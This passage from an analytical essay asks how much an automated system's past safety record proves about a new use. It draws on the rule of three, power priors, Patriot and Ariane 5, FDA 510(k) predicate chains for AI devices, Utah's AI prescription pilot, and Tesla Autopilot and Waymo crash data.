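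Reassuring claims need the same check. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, also from 2018, concluded that the real risk behind commonly voiced fears was low, partly because those fears ignored how militaries use weapons within a larger process. That conclusion was about the technology and practices of 2018, and it applies to a drone that picks its own target in a city only if the drone is used within the same process.

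The attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a harder case, because the technology is clearly the right kind. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) says that the operators sent the drone towards the area and the AI reportedly chose which object to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the deaths as a reason for new rules. But CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and blew up before it reached its target. The deaths may therefore have resulted from poor flying, poor target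 selection by the model, or someone's decision to send an explosive drone into a city full of civilians. The attack is strong evidence against sending such drones into cities, but much weaker evidence about how well such a model recognises its targets.

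## How much a safety record proves about a new use

Once reviewers have chosen a reference class, they have to decide how much its record proves. A record proves less than most people expect, even in the simplest case, where a machine has never failed and will keep doing the same job in the same conditions.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the machine fails in a single use, and assume that one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of one clean use is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

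(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean uses, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out an injury rate of 3%. The rule works for more than about 30 cases, and shorter records need the exact equation. If all nine of Patriot's engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 succeeded, the equation gives an upper bound of 28% on its failure rate, so a weapon that failed a quarter of the time could have produced the same record by chance.

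The bound is a worst case and may be far above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can lead to mistakes in later decisions, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". An engineer who has studied the machine's design may have good reason to expect a much lower failure rate. But the argument then depends partly on the design, and the engineer has to show why the design justifies that expectation.

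### One failure in a billion hours

For some machines, even a very long clean record is too short to show that they meet their safety target. U.S. guidance for airliners calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that the target has been met would take three billion hours without such a failure.

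They also say that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how long NASA might have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

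Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Adding a backup doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it, as Butler and Finelli show. They also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would explain. A person supervising a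 machine is a backup too, and automation bias makes that person more likely to be wrong when the machine is, so an advocate can't simply multiply the machine's error rate by the operator's.

Cars have a less demanding standard to meet, but the numbers are still large. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. In a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if it resembled the human one. (Robotaxi fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, which shortens the wait.)

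Machines can still be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, and the evidence came from many copies in daily use. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. They wrote that cheap computing lets engineers simulate far more tests, though the doubt is then about whether the test equipment is right.

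Old systems therefore have a great many hours of real use, which are valuable and which a new system can't get quickly. An advocate would understandably want to count those hours as evidence for the new system.

### The same machine at fifty times the risk

The rule of three applies only if future uses resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini write that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system, for instance, can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

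A machine's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation arises. To use invented numbers, a machine might fail once in 100,000 routine cases and once in 100 ambiguous ones, and ambiguous cases might make up 0.1% of its old job but 10% of its new one.

| Per million uses | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
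| Failures in routine cases | 10 | 9 |
| Failures in ambiguous cases | 10 | 1,000 |
| All failures | 20 | 1,009 |

The failure rate rises from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,000, or roughly fiftyfold, although nobody has touched the machine.

Now suppose the advocate has a record of 10,000 uses in the old job. At a rate of 1 failure in 50,000, there is about an 82% chance that none of them failed. The advocate could then correctly report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for the old mix of cases, but the failure rate in the new job is more than three times that bound.

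A closer look at the record would have shown that only about 10 of the 10,000 uses were ambiguous. Ten clean results leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in ambiguous cases. The record provides a lot of evidence about routine cases, which were never the main worry, but very little about the ambiguous cases that will make up most of the new job.

The same arithmetic can also support an advocate's case. A machine that has performed well in a crowded, confusing setting should do better in a simpler one, provided the simpler one has no new kinds of cases. A reviewer who automatically discounts every old record would miss this.

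Sometimes the machine changes too. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND calculation dated, partly because every software update could invalidate earlier experience. The earlier miles still provide some evidence, since most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. But even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so someone has to show which behaviour stayed the same.

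### Counting old uses at a discount

Statisticians can give an old record partial weight, although people often argue as if it must count in full or not at all. One method is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. It takes the likelihood of the old data, which is the probability of getting those data at a given failure rate, and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. That power is the weight given to the old record.

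If the failure rate is p, the likelihood of n clean uses is (1 − p)^n. Giving the record a weight of w raises this to the power w, and the result, (1 − p)^(wn), is the likelihood of wn clean uses. At a weight of 0.01, 10,000 old uses count as 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 0.03% to about 3%.

| Weight | What 10,000 clean old uses count as | Upper bound | Clean new trials needed for a 1% bound |
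|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3% | 200 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 300 |

Choosing the weight is the hard part. In the invented example, there is a reasonable case for 0.01. The old record contains about 10 ambiguous cases, as many as would be expected in 100 uses in the new job. If nearly all the danger lies in such cases, a reviewer learns about as much from 10,000 old uses as from 100 new ones. This assumes that ambiguous cases are no harder in the new job than in the old one. If they are harder, the weight should be lower.

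More old data can't make up for a difference in conditions. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight on old data that gives the best predictions on average. The weight depends on D, which measures how far outcomes under the old conditions differ from those under the new ones. When the only unknown is a single failure rate, the old record can be worth at most 1/(2D) new observations. If D is 0.005, the limit is 100, whether the old record holds 10,000 uses or 10 million. Reznik also finds that counting a large, mismatched record at full weight gives far worse predictions than using no old data.

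The formula can't replace judgment, because someone who knew D exactly would already know a great deal about the new conditions. But a rough estimate of D gives predictions almost as good as the exact value. Another approach is to use the new data to set the weight, which requires having some. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that a standard version of this approach never gives the old data full weight, even when the old and new data agree perfectly.

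Anyone who cites an old safety record to support a new use should have to justify how much weight the record gets. Drug regulation offers a model. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the U.S. drug regulator's draft guidance, includes borrowing data from earlier trials among its examples. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the guidance's central message to be that companies must justify their starting assumptions, especially when they borrow outside data, and examine in advance how the trial design would perform.

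The developer of an automated system could justify the weight it gives the old safety record by counting the difficult cases in that record, explaining how common they will be in the new job, and fixing the weight before seeing any new results. The developer should also simulate how often the evaluation plan would approve a system that is unsafe in the new job, and show the result for several weights. If the system looks acceptable only at a weight of 1, where old results count as much as new ones, the whole case depends on the two jobs being the same.

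Critics should discount old accidents in the same way. Discounting leaves the observed failure rate unchanged but makes the evidence for it much weaker. At a weight of 0.1, two failures in 11 uses count as 0.2 failures in 1.1 uses, which is still a rate of 18%.

### Two Patriot losses and three denominators

Patriot's 18% was uncertain even before any discount. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 11 is 2.3% to 51.8%, so the record could come from a weapon that hits friendly forces in one engagement out of 43 or in about half of them. The interval is also valid only if the risk was the same in all 11 engagements, which it probably wasn't, because commanders changed their procedures after the first loss.

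Scharre measured the two losses per engagement and per opportunity for a mistake. They can also be measured per coalition flight. (If all 60 batteries had tracked all 41,000 flights, there would have been 2.46 million opportunities.)

| Two losses divided by | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | When Patriot fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
| 41,000 coalition flights | About 1 in 20,000 | How likely is Patriot to shoot down a given flight? |
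| Millions of friendly tracks | About 1 in a million | How often does tracking a friendly aircraft end in a shot at it? |

The last rate leaves out every misclassification that somebody caught in time.

The rate per engagement depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires, which has nothing to do with how well Patriot works. If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been 0.2% of its targets instead of the 18% that alarmed the Army, but the same three people would have died. The rate per flight is a better starting point for predicting losses in a future war. At that rate, Patriot would shoot down about 20 friendly aircraft in a war with ten times as many flights, if the crews, transponders and airspace were no better.

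The engagements can also be split by how the computer classified the target. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the war. Its jobs were to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those targets were real. The only supposed radar-homing missile it engaged was the Tornado. One case is far too few to give a useful rate, but Patriot's success against ballistic missiles isn't evidence for its reliability in the self-defence role.

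### What "proven in use" has to mean

Safety engineers have rules for relying on past records. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant before it overheats. It sorts safety functions into four levels, with stricter limits on failure at each higher level, and lets engineers use operating experience as evidence for existing software. They call a component with a good enough history "proven in use".

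*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives figures for a function that runs continuously and may fail at most once in 100 million hours. Showing that the function meets this limit takes 300 million hours without a failure at 95% confidence, which follows from the rule of three, and 460 million hours at 99% confidence.

They describe a customer who wants to use an operating system in a critical job and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, well above what the third level requires. The customer would like to plug in the number and be done. Ladkin and Littlewood say that this generally won't work, because the number means something only if several things hold:

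- The inputs in the new job must have the same distribution as those in the old one.
- The program must start each run from a known state, with nothing left over from the previous run that affects it.
- The chance of failure must stay constant over time.
- Someone must have noticed and recorded every past failure.
- Nothing unrecorded in the old surroundings can have been helping the program to work.

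They insist in the first condition that the inputs be "identical", not just similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's logs would probably leave this mode out as irrelevant. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new job, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

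The last condition is just as easy to miss. A developer had tried to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of trouble-free operation would not have revealed the dependence, because the signal had always been there.

Taken literally, the demand for identical inputs would disqualify almost every reused program. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that a complex operating system had met it. The standard's own, looser rule for proven-in-use components requires past conditions to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and requires engineers to analyse and test the effect of any differences. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as nobody quotes the 3/n figure as if the conditions had been identical.

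A maker's earlier successes are weaker evidence than a component's own history. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose last n products all met their reliability targets. Someone with no other information should estimate the next product's chance of meeting its target as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

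They are more favorable to gradual change. In conventional engineering, a firm can build trust by altering one part at a time and keeping each version in service long enough to establish its own safety record. This resembles precedent creep, except that the firm gathers evidence about each change before making the next. The method works less well for software, where a small change can have large effects.

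### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from French Guiana. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, the rocket lost its guidance data and swerved, then broke up and exploded, destroying the four scientific satellites it carried. Nobody was hurt.

An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software from Ariane 4, the previous rocket. Ariane 5 had two units that measured its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, and both ran this software. One routine aligned the instruments before launch. On earlier Arianes, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but it stayed in the software.

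The routine converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that couldn't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came close to that limit. The programmers had checked seven such conversions and protected four of them against overflow. They left this one and two others unprotected, partly to save computing time and partly because they judged, correctly for Ariane 4, that those values couldn't get too large.

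Ariane 5 took a different path and built up sideways speed about five times as fast. The number overflowed, and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit shut down about a twentieth of a second later, because it ran the same program and measured the same motion. The main computer then treated the failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

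In the terms of the earlier sum, a situation whose frequency had been zero on Ariane 4 arose on the first Ariane 5 flight. Ariane 4's record couldn't have revealed the problem, however many clean flights it contained, because none of them had fed the software a number that large. For that input n was zero, so 3/n gives no bound.

It was still reasonable to reuse the software, since a new program would have had its own faults and no record. The mistake was to keep the judgment that the number would stay small without checking it against the new rocket's path, which the unit's specification left out. The board found that the supplier could have exposed the fault before launch by testing the unit on the ground with simulated Ariane 5 flight data.

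## The same argument for medical devices and driverless cars

The Ariane 5 engineers applied an old judgment to a new rocket without checking that it still held. U.S. law lets the makers of most medical devices rely on old judgments deliberately, with some checks. If a new device is similar enough to one already on the market, its maker usually doesn't have to prove independently that it is safe. People once defended driverless cars in a similar way, by comparing them with lifts and aircraft, but at least one company's cars now have a long record of their own.

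### How a new device borrows an old one's approval

In 1976 Congress sorted medical devices into three classes, from toothbrushes in class I to high-risk implants in class III. A new device starts in class III and normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most makers avoid this by submitting a 510(k), named after a section of the law. In it, they claim that their device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate device.

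FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the questions that reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration ask:

1. Is the predicate eligible? It must date from before 28 May 1976, belong to a type that the FDA has moved to a lower class, or have come through the 510(k) route itself.
2. Does the new device have the same intended use?
3. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source?
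4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. If they don't, do the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

If there is no eligible predicate, the use is new, or the differences raise different questions, the maker has to seek premarket approval or, for a device of low or moderate risk, use the De Novo route. Otherwise, the more the device differs from its predicate, the more evidence the maker has to provide. In one of the guidance's examples, a maker puts a new coating on a knee implant. The predicate can be an older coated knee implant but not a hip implant, even one with exactly the same coating. The maker may still use the methods that were used to test the hip implant.

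The 510(k) route has the same form as the argument from existing automation. Questions 2 to 5 test the likeness premise fairly carefully. The acceptance premise gets less attention because the FDA relies partly on its earlier decision about the predicate. A cleared device can also become the next predicate, so the law allows chains of any length.

### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip implant

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace one of these chains to its beginning. The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different socket components.

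The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

The ASR XL had the same problem. In September 2008, two months after the FDA's decision, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat operations. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

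Both premises had failed. RAPS reports that each of the implant's main features resembled one in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. The acceptance premise failed more badly, because the original hips had a known bad record and still counted as predicates. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can remain a predicate unless the FDA orders it off the market or a court rules against it. The legal test for a predicate is therefore that nobody has banned it, which is much weaker than requiring that it worked.

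The FDA has since closed some of the gaps. Its 2014 guidance rules out a "split predicate", where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. It's not clear that this rule would have stopped the ASR XL, since the devices it descended from were all hip implants. The guidance also still lets a maker combine the outer part of one catheter with the tip of another. In 2016 the agency required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips. Its 2023 draft advice on choosing predicates recommends avoiding devices with design-related recalls, but the FDA noted that this advice didn't change the legal standard.

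### The defence of the route

Ardaugh and colleagues chose an implant they knew had failed, so its history can't show how often the 510(k) route goes wrong. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the route as the right approach for most devices and reports that about 98% of devices needing review before sale take it. Many of these devices are small changes to familiar products. If every new catheter needed its own trial, patients would wait longer for improvements and pay more for them. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) and $540,783 for premarket approval, not including the cost of any trials.

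Defenders also point to low recall rates. Ralph Hall, a law professor, studied recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall of the most serious kind. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues looked at 113 serious recalls from the same years and found that 71% involved devices from the 510(k) route. The figures are compatible because Hall's is a share of all submissions and Zuckerman's is a share of serious recalls.

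If 98% of reviewed devices take the route and account for 71% of the serious recalls, they have fewer serious recalls per device than devices with premarket approval. But those include heart valves and pacemakers, which are more dangerous to begin with. Neither figure shows how many harmful devices a trial would have stopped. A recall also depends on someone noticing the problem, and two national registries were tracking the ASR XL.

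The defence is convincing for a catheter with a slightly different tip, but less so for an implant that may take years to fail and needs surgery to remove.

### AI devices and their predicates

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026 and that none used generative AI. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* puts the number at 1,376 of the 1,430 devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year.

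Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, along with the devices' tasks and any recalls. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. The AI's task changed frequently along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

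A newer study suggests that the pattern has lasted. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues extracted data by hand from the FDA's public summaries of 168 AI devices from 2024. (The FDA later added more devices for that year, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 253.) Of the 168, 159 used the 510(k) route, relying on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo.

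The median predicate was 2.2 years old. At that pace, a chain can add four links in about nine years, so AI devices could move far from their first predicate much faster than hip implants did.

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that rules designed for catheters and leg braces no longer fit neural networks with billions of parameters. But an older device without AI can still be a suitable predicate. Suppose an older program measures the volume of a heart from a scan using fixed rules, and a new one does it with a trained model. Both results can be checked against careful measurements by specialists, and the FDA can ask for that check because the technology differs. A change of task is more worrying. Software that measures a tumour and software that decides which patient a doctor sees first may both analyse the same scan, but a mistake by the second can delay a patient's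 care.

Much therefore depends on the data makers submit at the last step. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the share of sick patients the device correctly flagged and the share of healthy ones it correctly cleared. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain. But randomised trials are rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six among 691 devices.

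### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed an AI system to do part of a doctor's job without comparing it to any predicate device. Under an agreement with the state, the start-up Doctronic may renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The agreement is part of a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials relax certain rules for a limited time and watch the results. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the state had approved a 12-month demonstration.

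The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). It can supply 30 to 90 days of a medicine the patient already takes, but no controlled substances (The AI Institute for Gastroenterology, *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*). A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that about 10% of prescriptions get a random safety review (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). If the AI doesn't approve a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician (Medical Economics, 2026).

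Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start. A clinician has diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so the AI mainly has to notice whether something has changed. Delays also harm patients, who miss doses when they run out of pills. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to a patient's health record from a regular provider. It rightly compared the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

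The evidence for the system's performance is weaker than its safeguards. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but that figure comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, where patients arrive with a new complaint, and a plan that matches a physician's can still be wrong. The 250 renewals reviewed in each class are better evidence because they test the actual task. Even if all 250 were faultless, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. The random reviews are therefore important, and the state should publish the results.

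The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that proponents of much wider AI prescribing want to update the laws that limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine who isn't opposed to AI prescribing, told the newspaper that "we have crossed a threshold" by in effect licensing something that isn't human. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles expects the pilot to prompt broader discussion of regulation.

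This is evidence that people discuss the pilot and wider prescribing together, but not that advocates already use the first to justify the second. Wider prescribing was also proposed before the pilot, in a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 that would have let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA cleared it. If someone does cite Utah to support letting AI write first prescriptions, the obvious reply is that no clinician will have made the diagnosis beforehand.

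### Lifts without operators

Chris Urmson, then head of the Google project that became Waymo, compared driverless cars with lifts in Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are Like Elevators* (2015). He said people once thought lifts were so complicated that they needed an operator, until they "realized they didn't really need the person there to press the button."

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the same comparison that March. According to Gizmodo's transcript, he said driverless cars would become normal, "like an elevator", and that "simple circuitry" had replaced the lift operator. Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying of driverless cars at the same event, "I almost view it as a solved problem." He repeated the comparison when he presented Tesla's Cybercab in October 2024. He said that lift operators sometimes got tired and cut somebody in half, but that people now press a button without thinking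 about it, and "that's how cars will be" (*Tesla CEO Elon Musk on the Cybercab* (2024)).

This is reasonable as a prediction about attitudes. People do stop worrying about machines that work, and many passengers now ride calmly in driverless taxis. But riders' comfort doesn't make a car safe, and the lift's safety record depends on things a car lacks. A lift moves along fixed rails in a closed shaft with no other traffic, and its doors must be shut before it moves. If anything goes wrong, it can nearly always stop safely, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

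Musk himself described this difference in 2015, when he said that driving gets easier above 50 miles an hour because "the set of possibilities are reduced", according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Thinks Drivers Could Be Outlawed In The Future*. Business Insider reported that he also said Tesla's hardware at the time couldn't drive safely at 30 miles an hour with children playing. A car on a street with children has to handle far more possibilities than a lift, which has almost none in its shaft.

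### Autopilots in aircraft and cars

Musk told Bloomberg in May 2013 that autopilot was a good thing to have in planes, "and we should have it in cars." Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. When the German government objected to the name in 2016, Tesla replied that aviation had long used the word for systems that a human pilot supervises.

That is accurate, but airline pilots train for years and practise handling failures in simulators. They also usually have some time to work out what has gone wrong, because controllers normally keep cruising airliners at least five nautical miles apart, or 1,000 feet apart vertically, whereas a driver at 70 miles an hour covers 100 feet in about a second. Even trained pilots can fail to take over safely when automation fails. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot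 disconnected. The crew had more than four minutes but never regained control, and all 228 people aboard died. The comparison with aircraft supports, at most, automation with an attentive, well-trained supervisor.

Tesla's drivers were often inattentive. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. The board partly blamed the design, which let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it wasn't meant for.

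The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, was at first more favourable. In January 2017 it found no defect and reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed automatic steering. Two years later, the consultancy Quality Control Systems obtained the data and showed that mileage was missing for most of the cars, so the 40% figure was no longer evidence of safety. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate had risen by 59%. This is only weak evidence of danger, because those cars may not have been typical.

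NHTSA opened a larger investigation in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. It dismissed about half because the data were insufficient or Autopilot wasn't relevant. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also criticised the name, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control. A car buyer may know only the word, without the training pilots get in what an autopilot can't do. NHTSA's crash counts show that many drivers weren't providing the supervision that the comparison with aircraft depends on. They don't show that Autopilot was more dangerous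 than ordinary driving, because they don't include the miles driven.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. NHTSA soon opened another inquiry, to assess whether the fix was adequate, after more crashes in cars that had received it.

### Waymo's own record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, can argue from its own driving record rather than by analogy with lifts or aircraft. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

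| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%. The 95% interval for the count of three serious crashes extends to about nine, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

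Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check much of it. NHTSA requires the crash reports, Waymo publishes the data behind the comparison, and journals have reviewed earlier versions of the research. Some of Waymo's choices affect the result. For example, people don't report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

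The comparison also covers all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is fair for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re narrowed the comparison to people driving recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles don't explain the difference, but drunk driving might explain some of it.

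It's still uncertain how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. At the average U.S. rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison, so Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. One person died in January 2025 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

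Remote staff can also give a car information when it meets something confusing. The cars and these staff therefore produced the record together, so a company that copied only the software couldn't claim it.

### New cities, snow and freeways

The size of the improvement varies a great deal between cities, mainly because human drivers do.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
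|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 across the five cities, while the human rate more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For a sixth city with similar roads and weather, Waymo's rate is therefore a better guide than the headline figure of 82%. The similar rates in five rather different cities are good evidence that the system can handle a change of city.

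The evidence is weaker for rare outcomes in newer cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. None of the five areas gets much snow either. Almost no miles were driven on snow, so the other 271 million can't set a useful limit on the crash rate there. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

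Waymo is moving into these conditions. In July 2026 it said it would soon start driving without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, and in August it announced driverless testing on Dallas freeways. It is also putting its system into a new vehicle, a Hyundai. Waymo begins with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees, and finally the public. This staged approach uses an old record much better than the lift comparison does, because each stage can reveal a difference before the public depends on the car.

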